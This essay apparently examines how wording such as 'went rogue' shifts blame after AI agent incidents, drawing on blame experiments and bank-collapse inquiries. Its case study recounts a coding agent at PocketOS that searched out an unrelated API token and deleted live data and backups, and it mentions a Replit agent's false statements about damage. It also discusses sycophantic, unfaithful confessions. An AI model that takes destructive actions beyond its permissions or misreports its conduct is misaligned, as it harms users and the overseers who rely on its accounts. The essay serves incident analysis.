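Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, described AI as a person in much more detail. In one experiment, with 163 participants, some read about an AI called Tay that unfairly decided who got COVID-19 vaccines first or suppressed important news. Tay was described as a tall 30-year-old man with a dog and a favourite film. In another, with 101 participants, an AI that showed violent videos to a small child was called Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. The comparison groups read about an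 AI without a personality. Participants rated each party's blame separately in the Tay experiment but had to divide 100% of the blame between the parties in the Tony experiment.

| Experiment | Form of the answer | Blame on the AI, impersonal → personal | Blame on the company, impersonal → personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, "Tay" | Separate ratings, 1 to 7 | 2.4 → 3.0 | 5.6 → 6.0 |
| Joo, "Tony" | Shares of 100% | 6% → 10% | 29% → 23% |
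| Petersen and Almor | Separate ratings, 1 to 100 | 49 → 50 | 69 → 72 |

In both of Joo's experiments, people blamed the AI more when it was given a personality, though still far less than they blamed the humans. The company's blame fell only when people had to divide blame into shares that added up to 100%, and that result barely passed a lenient statistical test. When people rated each party's blame separately, the company's blame rose slightly, which may have been chance.

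Petersen and Almor report that active wording reduced the responsibility people attributed to the company. This result comes from a statistical model that accounts for the students' experience with AI, and the raw averages moved slightly in the opposite direction. The study is therefore weak evidence that grammar alone changes how responsible the company seems.

Epstein and colleagues found a clearer shift when participants read about a valuable picture made with AI. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read that the AI was an artist. The second group assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. A company that deploys an agent resembles the artist more than the technologist, so calling the agent a rogue might move blame from the deployer to the developer. The comparison is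 loose because nobody at Fernhill was competing with the agent for credit.

In the largest wording experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 people read several pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral wording. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for harms in short scenarios. For these rankings and nearly every other opinion measured, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings.

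Two features of the study's design limit how far its findings apply to incident reports. The human-like passages described how models "think and make the decisions they do", which is much milder than "went rogue", and they were general explanations rather than accounts of a failure. The researchers also gave 97 other people alarming articles about AI catastrophe, to check that reading could change opinions at all. The articles changed their views on AI's effect on society and on safety testing, but not their rankings of the user or the developer. These rankings may be hard to change with any single text.

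Studies of robots suggest that autonomy affects blame at least as much as a human appearance does. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites one experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for the same failure. It also cites one in which people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even when the autonomous behaviour had not contributed to the task. In *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025), participants blamed a robot about as much as the surroundings when they read that it was not autonomous, and almost as much as a human when they read that it was. Saying that an AI agent "went rogue" describes it as autonomous, so the phrase may affect blame more than giving the agent a name and a guitar.

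### The user, the developer and the machine

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) directly varied the AI's autonomy. British and American participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

| What Brown did | Blame on the AI | Blame on Brown |
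|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Asked it to "generate money quickly" | 74 | 50 |
| Only mentioned needing money | 73 | 49 |

The AI took most of the blame once it had chosen the method. Choosing the goal as well made no further difference. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown decided to rob the bank. Brown's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. Other research is divided on whether people judge humans or machines more harshly. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which participants held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident, and another in which participants judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it.

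A further experiment, with 159 participants, added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested the AI properly. Averaged over both versions, participants blamed the developer more than Brown (62) or the AI (59). The exception was when Brown had ordered the hacking. Participants then blamed Brown most (88), followed by the developer (78) and the AI (49).

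Adding the developer hardly changed how people judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of Brown compared with those from the earlier participants, most clearly when Brown had only asked for money. Ratings of Brown fell even though the new story also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. This comparison is less reliable than the results within each experiment because the groups were recruited at different times and read somewhat different stories.

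These stories describe the AI in human terms. It "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to rob a bank, yet readers blamed the developer heavily once they knew what the developer had neglected. By contrast, the mock juror who spared the company in the data-loss story cited a lack of information about what the company had done. Leaving a control failure out of a postmortem may protect an organization more than any description of the agent.

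People can also assign more responsibility to humans when an AI is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that people do this in mixed teams because they see the AI as constrained by its role and therefore less autonomous than its human teammate. This fits Brown's case, where the human bore most of the blame as long as the AI was following orders. It also implies that describing an agent as acting freely could reduce the responsibility assigned to the human.

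### Whether blame is a fixed sum

A path model of blame, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, helps to explain when the machine's share comes out of the organization's. According to the model, a person who judges someone's part in a bad event works through a series of questions:

1. **Cause:** Did they contribute to the event?
2. **Intention:** Did they do it on purpose? If so, the judge considers their reasons.
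3. **Duty:** If it was not on purpose, should they have prevented it?
4. **Capacity:** Could they have prevented it?

Fernhill contributed to the loss of its bookings by leaving a powerful key where the agent could read it. It did not intend the loss, but it had a duty to protect its customers' bookings and could have moved the key in minutes. Fernhill is therefore blameworthy whatever anyone thinks of the agent. Saying that the agent "went rogue" changes how people judge the agent's intention, but it doesn't change these facts about Fernhill.

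Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on their jurors, using yes-or-no questions about each party. When the answers implied that one party deserved more blame than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. The model therefore predicts the order of blame well but the amounts poorly.

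The model doesn't require the amounts of blame to add up to a fixed total. Suppose someone reads the mechanical summary of Fernhill's incident and divides 100 points of blame, giving 20 to the agent and 80 to Fernhill. After reading the moral summary, the same reader decides that the agent deserves 50. If the total is fixed, Fernhill's blame must fall from 80 to 50, even though the reader has learned no new fact in its favour.

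Now suppose the reader rates each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The agent's rating rises from 20 to 50, and Fernhill's stays at 80. The reader blames Fernhill as much as before, but a researcher who converted the ratings into percentages of the total would report that Fernhill's share had dropped from 80% to 62%, because the total rose from 100 to 130.

Joo's results follow this pattern. The company received less blame when participants had to divide 100% of the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. The two experiments used different stories, so the answer format may not fully explain the difference. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) cites research in which people who thought an AI had meant to cause harm blamed both the AI and its developer. In a first study by Epstein and colleagues, participants who saw the AI as more human-like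 assigned more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and no less to the artist.

But judgments made on separate scales can still affect each other. When Epstein and colleagues changed the description in their second study, participants held the artist less responsible. Carro and Lagnado found a similar effect when they split their AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Participants' blame of Brown for asking for money dropped from 50 to 28, although nobody had told them to divide a fixed amount of blame. Mechanical descriptions typically split a system into components, so they too can reduce the blame placed on a human.

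In these experiments, when participants rated blame on separate scales, the people they blamed less were mostly the AI's users, not the companies that made it. One possible reason is that a more capable or complicated machine makes the user seem less able to prevent the harm, which is a judgment about capacity in the path model. Saying "the agent went rogue" could reduce the blame on Fernhill in the same way, if readers take it to mean that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. A postmortem can prevent that inference by listing the controls that failed.

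Asking about several parties at once may itself lead people to blame one party less when they blame another more. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a study of blame for people in authority and their subordinates, raises the possibility that participants would blame both more if they judged each alone. Some philosophers also treat blame as a total. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* asks how small portions of blame, spread over many people, could add up to the right amount. A postmortem, unlike a court dividing damages, doesn't need shares that total 100%, so Fernhill can describe the agent's search for another key in full without shortening its list of failed controls.

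### Members of the public and investigators

The participants in these experiments were all students or members of the public who read a short story and gave an opinion. They had none of the logs that an investigator could check. Petersen and Almor warn that technology workers may respond quite differently from their students, who typically rated their experience with AI at about 10 out of 100.

Engineers who investigate their own team's failure also have more at stake than the uninvolved readers in experiments. Joo cites research by Dong and Bocian in which people held AI responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. If engineers do the same, those experiments could underestimate how tempted a team would be to blame a rogue agent when the team had given it access.

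Another gap is that this research hardly covers deployers such as Fernhill, which bought an agent and set its permissions badly. The experiments by Joo, by Petersen and Almor, and by Carro and Lagnado asked about whoever had made the AI. None of these experiments asked participants to find out what had gone wrong, so in a similar experiment someone could give Fernhill 80 points of blame without asking who was supposed to read the alerts.

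## How blaming something outside changes what gets corrected

Managers at Fernhill who blame the agent may leave their own permissions unchanged. Bernard Weiner's theory of motivation gives a reason to expect this. According to Weiner, people who fail try to change the cause of the failure only if they think they can control it. A student who blames a bad mark on a harsh teacher, rather than on too little work, sees no reason to study more.

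The theory is about individuals, and an agent is less clearly outside a company than a teacher is outside a student. Fernhill didn't train the model, but the company chose the agent, gave it a task and decided what it could read.

### What groups changed after a failure

Bazarova and Hancock (2012), in *Attributions After a Group Failure*, tested whether blame affects what a group does next. They asked 58 groups of three students to rank five fictional employees for bonuses. The students sat in separate rooms and discussed the ranking by online chat. The experimenter then told every group that it had placed only two employees correctly, regardless of how it had ranked them.

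The experimenter also steered each group towards one explanation. Members had to write about how one factor had affected the result: their own performance, the other members' performance, the group's teamwork, or having to work by instant messaging. They could then chat freely before ranking a second set of employees.

| What members blamed | Time spent on individual rankings | Chance of reporting a new way of communicating | Chance of a high-quality decision |
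|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 4.0 minutes | 8% | 57% |
| The group as a whole | 3.3 minutes | 22% | 62% |
| The other members | 1.8 minutes | 17% | 23% |
| Instant messaging | 2.1 minutes | 31% | 44% |

Students who blamed themselves or the whole group tried harder, spending longer on their own rankings before the second discussion. Those who blamed instant messaging were the most likely to change how the group worked, for example by speaking in a fixed order. A simple reading of Weiner would predict the opposite. The two responses resemble weak and strong corrective actions, because trying harder depends entirely on people's care, while a new procedure gives them some help.

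Groups in which people blamed the other members did worst. They made poorer decisions, and their ratio of negative to positive remarks was about seven times that of the other groups.

The evidence for the extra time is fairly strong. For the other differences, Bazarova and Hancock used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With a two-tailed test, the difference in decision quality would still pass the usual threshold for significance, but the difference in new procedures would narrowly miss it. The groups that changed their procedures most did not clearly make better decisions. The bad news was also invented, so there was no real fault to find, and the experiment shows how blame affects what people do after a failure but not whether it helps them correct the right thing.

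Fernhill's staff could see the agent as a colleague who let them down, which is closest to blaming the other members, or as a tool with limits they could try to work around, like the chat system. Moral wording probably encourages the first view and mechanical wording the second. This is only a guess, since some of the harm in the experiment may have come from members having to work with people they had just blamed, and an agent has no morale to damage. Still, an outside cause can prompt people to make changes if they believe they can do something about it.

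### Surgeons and their failures

Field studies of learning from failure usually measure performance and infer what people blamed. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino used records of 6,516 heart operations by 71 Massachusetts surgeons who were learning to bypass blocked arteries without stopping the heart between 1999 and 2009. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, and accounted for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

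Surgeons with more past failures later had more patient deaths, while those with more past successes had fewer. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's past failures was associated with a 76% decline in performance, and the same increase in past successes was associated with a 46% improvement. Failures by colleagues at the same hospital were associated with an improvement of about 38%, though the evidence for this was weaker.

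KC and colleagues suggest that surgeons blame their own failures on bad luck or difficult cases, but blame their colleagues' failures on mistakes they can avoid making themselves. But nobody asked the surgeons what they blamed. Surgeons with several deaths may have started taking patients who were sicker than their records showed, which would produce a similar pattern.

The surgery study also calls for caution because Francesca Gino co-wrote it. Between 2021 and 2023, journals retracted four other papers she co-wrote because of concerns about their data. The surgery study used surgical records rather than the kind of experiment that raised those concerns, but it should still carry little weight until other researchers repeat it. The same applies to *'My Bad!'* (Myers, Staats and Gino, 2015), a working paper based partly on laboratory data. It reports that people are more likely to blame themselves,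 and then to put more effort into learning, when it is clear who was responsible.

The surgeons seemed to learn from failures that they probably blamed on colleagues, so their results, if they hold up, don't support a general rule that blaming someone else prevents learning. A company might likewise learn more from reading about another deployer's agent than from its own incident, because it is easy to admit that another company set permissions badly. Research on whole organizations is mixed. KC and colleagues cite some studies in which organizations learned more from failure than from success, and others in which they learned less.

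### How much to learn when something else may be the cause

Sometimes it is right not to learn from a failure. If a flood destroys Fernhill's servers, the company should not conclude that its AI agent had too many permissions. In *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019) studied how much people should revise their beliefs when a hidden agent may have caused the result. "Agent" here means any unseen cause that can intervene, such as a thief.

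Their research uses a game about mining for gold. A player repeatedly chooses between two mines, one of which pays more often. In one territory, a bandit sometimes replaces the gold with rocks, whichever mine the player has chosen. The player knows about the bandit but never knows for certain when the bandit has struck. Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, in *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (2021), give the rule for updating the player's estimate of how often a mine pays:

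**new estimate = old estimate + ψ × α × (result − old estimate)**

The result is 1 for gold and 0 for rocks. The learning rate, α, sets how far one result can move the estimate. ψ (psi) is the probability that the result came from the player's own choice and not from the bandit. The player makes the full correction when ψ is 1 and none when it is 0.

Suppose the bandit strikes on 30% of turns, as in the 2021 experiment. A player who thinks a mine pays 70% of the time digs there and finds rocks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives ψ in three steps:

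1. The chance that the bandit stayed away and the mine failed by itself is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
2. The chance that the bandit struck, which always produces rocks, is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.
3. The probability that the mine was responsible is therefore 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.30), or about 0.41.

With a learning rate of 0.2, a player who ignored the bandit would lower the estimate from 0.70 to 0.56, while one who allowed for the bandit would lower it only to 0.64. If the player had found gold instead, they would have corrected the estimate fully, because this bandit never leaves gold.

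Adults behave roughly as the rule predicts. The 2019 paper reports this pattern in two experiments, with 80 and 255 participants, and Dorfman and colleagues found it again in 2021 in 31 people who played the game in a brain scanner. *When success doesn't stick* describes a similar experiment in which a "devil robot" sometimes worsened the feedback people got on their performance. Feedback changed their expectations about half as much when they thought the robot had altered it. People with higher self-esteem were more likely to blame the robot for bad feedback and credit themselves for good feedback.

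Blaming a hidden agent doesn't always reduce learning, though. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning strengthens with age* (Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues, 2020), 90 people aged 7 to 25 played the mining game. Children blamed the hidden agents more often than older players, but most children still learned as if the agents did not exist. A company could likewise write that its agent "went rogue" and still correct the agent's permissions.

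The rule can also show how wording might affect Fernhill. Here the estimate is how strongly the managers believe that their controls will get them through a month without losing data. A month with a loss counts as 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The managers assume that an agent that goes rogue will cause a loss whatever the controls are. All the numbers here are invented.

| Summary the managers read | Belief in controls before the loss | Assumed chance that the agent goes rogue in a month | ψ | Belief in controls afterwards |
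|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 0.90 | 5% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Moral | 0.90 | 30% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Mechanical, but the managers were more confident | 0.99 | 5% | 0.16 | 0.91 |

If moral wording makes rogue agents seem common, the managers keep most of their confidence in the controls after the loss. In the last row, high initial confidence alone has much the same effect. Managers who were almost sure of their controls find it hard to believe the controls failed, so they blame the agent even after reading a neutral summary.

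Real managers could also make the mistake in this calculation. The bandit can ruin the result whichever mine the player chooses, but Fernhill's agent could delete the live bookings only because it could read a powerful key. The agent's search and the exposed key caused the loss together, so blaming one is no reason to excuse the other. Fernhill would be right to discount the loss if the agent had exploited a flaw in a supplier's software and none of the company's controls could have stopped it. Fernhill's managers can also check the log, while the miners have to guess what the hidden agent did.

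A team can also make the same mistake in the other direction, by blaming only the misconfigured key and still expecting agents to stop when a login fails.

### What inquiries into rogue traders found

The closest historical parallel to the rogue agent comes from banking. In February 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures office in Singapore, lost £827 million in unauthorized trades. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion because of unauthorized trades by Jérôme Kerviel. Both men deceived their employers about their trading, and both became known as rogue traders.

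The Governor of the Bank of England put overwhelming responsibility on Leeson and called the fraud "premeditated", according to The Independent. The official inquiry nevertheless found a "virtual total failure of risk management systems and controls" at Barings, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) put it. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, presented the findings to Parliament, describing Leeson's deception and then listing many of these failures (Hansard, 1995). Société Générale's inspectors also found serious weaknesses, which the trade publication Risk described in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* and *SG's Kerviel report blames supervisors and accomplice*.

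| Control | Barings | Société Générale |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities in 1994 | Kerviel had no supervisor for almost three months in 2007 |
| Division of duties | Leeson ran both the trading and the office that processed the trades | Different business units each held part of the controls |
| Checks on unusual activity | Managers did not ask why they were apparently lending clients over £300 million against £31 million of collateral | The bank did not monitor trades that somebody later cancelled or changed |
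| Response to warnings | Managers did not act on an internal audit that said Leeson should not run both offices | Staff too readily accepted Kerviel's explanations for 93 alerts |

The label didn't stop these investigators from looking at supervision. They listed the banks' own failures even though both traders had lied. Those lies gave the traders' supervisors a better excuse than Fernhill has, since its agent hid nothing. But nobody can say what the inquiries would have found if everyone had used a milder word. The losses were also so large that politicians, prosecutors and shareholders all wanted answers. About 40 internal auditors worked on the French report, according to the Mail & Guardian, whereas a company like Fernhill might assign one engineer for an afternoon.

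Barings also shows that a flattering description can delay a correction. At the time of the internal audit in August 1994, Leeson was apparently a star whose supposedly low-risk trades produced over 60% of the bank's worldwide revenue from derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Managers had the right finding six months before the collapse but did too little about it. Organizations could be similarly slow to correct an agent that gets a lot of work done.

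### Whether independence mattered more than the label

The British government lists the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) as an "independent report". The board was independent of Barings, but its chair was the Governor of the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings. Clarke therefore asked the board's independent members to review the regulators separately, with help from outside specialists. They criticized the Bank of England for informally relaxing a rule on large exposures in 1993 and then taking almost two years to reimpose it, but they held Barings' management responsible for the collapse.

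Critics thought this was too gentle. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* accuses the board of protecting the Bank of England by blaming a "rogue trader" and one of the Bank's senior managers. If that is right, the "rogue trader" label helped the Bank, as Barings' regulator, escape most criticism, even though Barings' managers were still criticized.

Inspectors appointed by Singapore's Ministry of Finance were harsher on the bank's managers. They blamed "institutional incompetence", according to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*. The Independent reported that they also rejected some executives' denials and thought Barings could probably have averted the collapse until February 1995. The inspectors had no ties to Barings or the Bank of England, but they had a reason to look for fault in London, because Singapore's futures exchange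 had also missed the trades.

Société Générale's own inspection department wrote *Mission Green* (2008) at the request of the bank's executive committee, although a committee of independent directors approved the scope and published the result. The inquiry was only partly independent, but its instructions still covered the bank's own failings. Société Générale explained that February that they called the event a "fraud" and also asked the inspectors to identify the "control malfunctions" that had allowed it. The Swedish hospital that asked its investigators for "a routine" gave them a much narrower task.

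The French inspectors also found that control staff had rarely broken the bank's procedures, according to Société Générale, but did not systematically look beyond what the procedures required. A search for rule-breakers would have missed this lack of further checking. In February the inspectors had found no accomplice, but by May they reported signs that a colleague had helped Kerviel, which the colleague denied.

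The investigators' independence probably affected who escaped criticism more than the label did. Their instructions may have mattered more for whether anyone examined the controls at all. But these are only a few famous cases, so we can't separate either influence from the effects of large losses or pressure from criminal investigations. A small deployer may not be able to afford an outside inquiry, but it can easily add a question about its own controls to the investigators' instructions.

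### The missing direct test

None of the research described so far gave engineers or investigators differently worded accounts of the same agent incident, and such a test may not exist yet.

The closest study is the construction-site experiment in *Accident Report Interpretation*, but its three reports differed in their facts as well as their style, and readers had nothing to investigate. The researchers note that participants also didn't face the politics that surround a real workplace accident, and call for further research to separate the effects of facts, methods and styles.

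Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway, in *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators using a common methodology*, studied how investigators' conclusions differ even when they all apply the same method to the same accident. They did not vary the wording, but differences of this kind determine how large a direct test of its effect would need to be.

Suppose investigators who read the same summary of Fernhill's incident typically differ by about one in the number of control failures they identify (a standard deviation of 1). If moral wording reduced the average from four failures to two, fewer than ten investigators per group would probably be enough to detect the effect. If it reduced the average by only half a failure, the test would need about 64 per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting that many experienced investigators would be expensive,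 and a small test that found no difference could easily have missed a real one.

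## What an agent's confession is worth as evidence

Within days of an agent incident in April 2026, the company that lost its data, its hosting provider, outside engineers and two public trackers gave differently worded accounts of it. The agent also gave one in answer to a question from the company's founder, who published it as a "written confession".

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder, told the story on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday, April 24, the agent took these steps:

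1. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores data.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent a single delete command with that token. Railway carried it out at once, and the live database disappeared along with its backups.

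The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The newest backup he could restore was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

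Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway had recovered the data by Sunday, about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. When Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone, he did not know that Railway kept disaster backups at another site.

Crane had also asked the agent why it deleted the volume. Its reply opened with a PocketOS rule against guessing and added, "and that's exactly what I did". It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the live system used the same volume or reading Railway's documentation. It quoted an instruction against destructive commands and ended with a list of failings under the words "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing". Earlier, in 2025, a Replit agent that had deleted a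 live database "admitted" to panicking, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, and also made false statements about the damage.

### What each account left out

The PocketOS confession covers only the agent's conduct. It does not mention the token, the backup design or the lack of a confirmation step. It also leaves out the agent's search for another credential, the behaviour most likely to cause trouble again. An engineer who had only the confession would probably conclude that the agent needed a firmer instruction to ask first, although PocketOS had already given it firm instructions.

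Even in admitting guilt, the agent went beyond the wording of the quoted rule. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent connected the two by calling the deletion "far worse than a force push", one of the git commands the rule names. The spirit of the rule surely covers the deletion, but an investigator who wanted to know whether the instructions were clear would learn more from the rule than from the apology.

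Crane used the word "confessed" in his title, but he still looked for control failures. He criticized Railway for deleting volumes without confirmation, issuing tokens with blanket powers and keeping backups in the volume they were meant to protect. He criticized Cursor for advertising guardrails that had not worked. He also argued that a system prompt can't be the only safety layer. Most of the changes he asked for would be strong corrective actions.

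However, Crane found them almost entirely in other companies, and summed up the event as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". All five of his demands were directed at vendors, so the post fails Woods and Cook's test of whether people propose changes for themselves after a failure. He had also contacted lawyers, which would give any founder a reason to leave out his own company's mistakes, whatever he thought of the agent.

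The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, also faulted PocketOS. The company had left a powerful key in its code. It must once have made backups outside Railway's volumes, since it had a copy from three months earlier, but it had stopped. It had not acted on a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The Daily WTF also guessed that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's approval step for outside tools. Those settings may not have applied, because the agent sent its command through a general-purpose command-line program.

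Many commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, made similar criticisms, and several were struck that Crane took no responsibility. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to the Australian Computer Society. His reply is accurate, but the agent could find the token only because PocketOS had left it in a file the agent could read.

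In Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that tokens with narrower permissions existed but that Railway's set-up process had not made the choice obvious. Deleting a volume on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the older method the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

| Control failure | The agent | Crane | Railway | The Daily WTF |
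|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token far more powerful than its purpose required | Not mentioned | Railway's fault | Partly its own confusing set-up process | Both companies' fault |
| Token stored where the agent could read it | Not mentioned | Mentioned, but only because Railway gave no warning | Mentioned | PocketOS's fault |
| Immediate deletion with no way to undo it | Not mentioned | Railway's fault | Acknowledged and fixed | Doubtful that an API needs a confirmation step |
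| Backups deleted with the volume | Not mentioned | Railway's fault | Fixed, and other copies survived | Railway's fault |
| No recent backup with another provider | Not mentioned | Mentioned only as an old backup | Not mentioned | PocketOS's fault |
| Written rules that nothing enforced | Admitted breaking them | Cursor's fault | Not mentioned | PocketOS's fault for relying on them |

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had caused the incident. Cooper thus placed the culprit on the customer's side, but said in the same sentence that the token had full permissions and that the old deletion route had no delay. Railway then added a 48-hour delay to that route and to the deletion of backups. So moral wording appeared alongside a strong corrective action here, and alongside a long list of faults in Crane's post.

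The accounts also differ on which controls would have worked. Crane wanted a confirmation step, but several Hacker News commenters thought an agent trying to finish its task would just confirm. Railway's fix, a delay, is probably better because it doesn't depend on what the agent does next. A narrower token might not have helped much either. The Daily WTF tried Railway's token system and found that even the narrowest kind allowed every action within one environment, so a token for managing live web domains could still have deleted the live database.

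### How public trackers recorded it

Researchers counting agent incidents often rely on public databases, and most readers may see only the short summaries. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to the agent's "autonomous decision" and to "misinterpreting a routine task", and omits the token. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent misunderstood the task. The agent met an obstacle and took a destructive way around it, which calls for different remedies than a misunderstanding would.

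The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* mentions a "broadly scoped API token" in its description and notes that Railway helped recover the data. But an automatic classification on the same page lists "AI" as the main cause and "unintentional" as the intent. A researcher who used only the classifications would count the PocketOS incident as an AI failure and not learn that a token was involved. The page also lists a news headline in which the agent "goes rogue", so it includes both mechanical and moral descriptions of the event.

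### How a model produces a confession

People remember at least something of what they did, which is why courts take an interest in confessions. A language model's answer comes about differently:

1. The scaffolding still holds the session as text, including the project's rules and the delete command.
2. The user's question goes at the end.
3. The model processes the whole text and generates a reply one small piece at a time, each piece being a likely continuation of everything before it.
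4. Because the rules and the deletion are both in the text, the model can compare them and list the rules that the deletion broke.

The last step works whether or not the rules influenced the original command. The Daily WTF makes this point about PocketOS, saying that the agent could recite its rules because they were still in its context. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly notes that the confession implies reasoning that was not evident when the agent deleted the data.

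*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) expresses the difference between a decision and its explanation in two equations:

**Y = f(X, U_Y)**

**Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)**

X is the text the model received, Y is its decision and Z is its explanation. U_Y and U_Z stand for hidden influences, such as patterns in the training data, the model's general tendencies and chance. At PocketOS, Y was the delete command and Z was the confession. The explanation depends on the text and the decision, but the hidden influences on the decision (U_Y) do not appear in the second equation. If the agent deleted the volume mainly because its training had rewarded finishing tasks quickly, the confession need not reflect that.

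*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes an agent's explanation as a separate computation that begins from the answer already given. That computation may use the same internal information that drove the decision, or it may build a plausible story from the answer alone. Investigators can't tell which happened by reading more transcripts, because an explanation can draw on a cause without naming it. They therefore can't determine how much the token mattered in the PocketOS case from the fact that the confession doesn't mention it.

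A confession's value as evidence also depends on whether the agent was questioned in the original session or a new one. An interviewer for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* asked Crane which it was. A model in a new session would have only whatever record Crane pasted in, so it would be commenting on a log much as an outsider would. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, and its article blames the "architecture" rather than the model, but its advice to demand the session log instead of the agent's story is sound whichever session the confession came from.

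### Why an accusing question gets a guilty answer

One side effect of training models to be helpful is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives sycophancy as one reason to doubt that models' explanations reflect the true causes of their decisions. Someone who asks an agent "Why did you break the rules?" has assumed that it broke them, and the easiest reply to produce is often one that accepts the assumption.

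*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six leading models matched answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. The researchers then revealed the correct matches and asked each model to explain its reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, typically to criticize its own reasoning. The researchers concluded that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

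The models may have been right to blame themselves, so the study does not show that they accept false accusations. It also did not test whether the self-criticism led to better answers. But if a model blames itself almost every time, an investigator learns very little from any one instance.

Bayes' rule shows how little an agent's confession is worth as evidence. Suppose Fernhill's investigators think there is a 50% chance (an invented figure) that the agent treated the database as live when it sent the delete command. They ask, "Why did you knowingly delete live data?" and the agent apologizes for doing so.

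| Question | Chance of admitting it if true | Chance of admitting it if false | Investigators' belief after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why did you knowingly delete live data?" | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| "Which database did you expect the command to affect?" | 80% | 20% | 80% |

An accusing question gets more admissions than a neutral one, but they are nearly worthless as evidence because the agent would probably have made them even if they were false. Admissions made in response to a neutral question are better evidence. Moral wording can therefore affect an investigation apart from any effect on blame. Investigators who already describe the agent as a rogue are likely to question it as one, and its answers will then seem to confirm the description.

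### How often explanations match causes

Experiments support the claim that language models' explanations are informative on average but often wrong about individual decisions. This is weaker than The Daily WTF's claim that a language model "cannot explain its reasoning".

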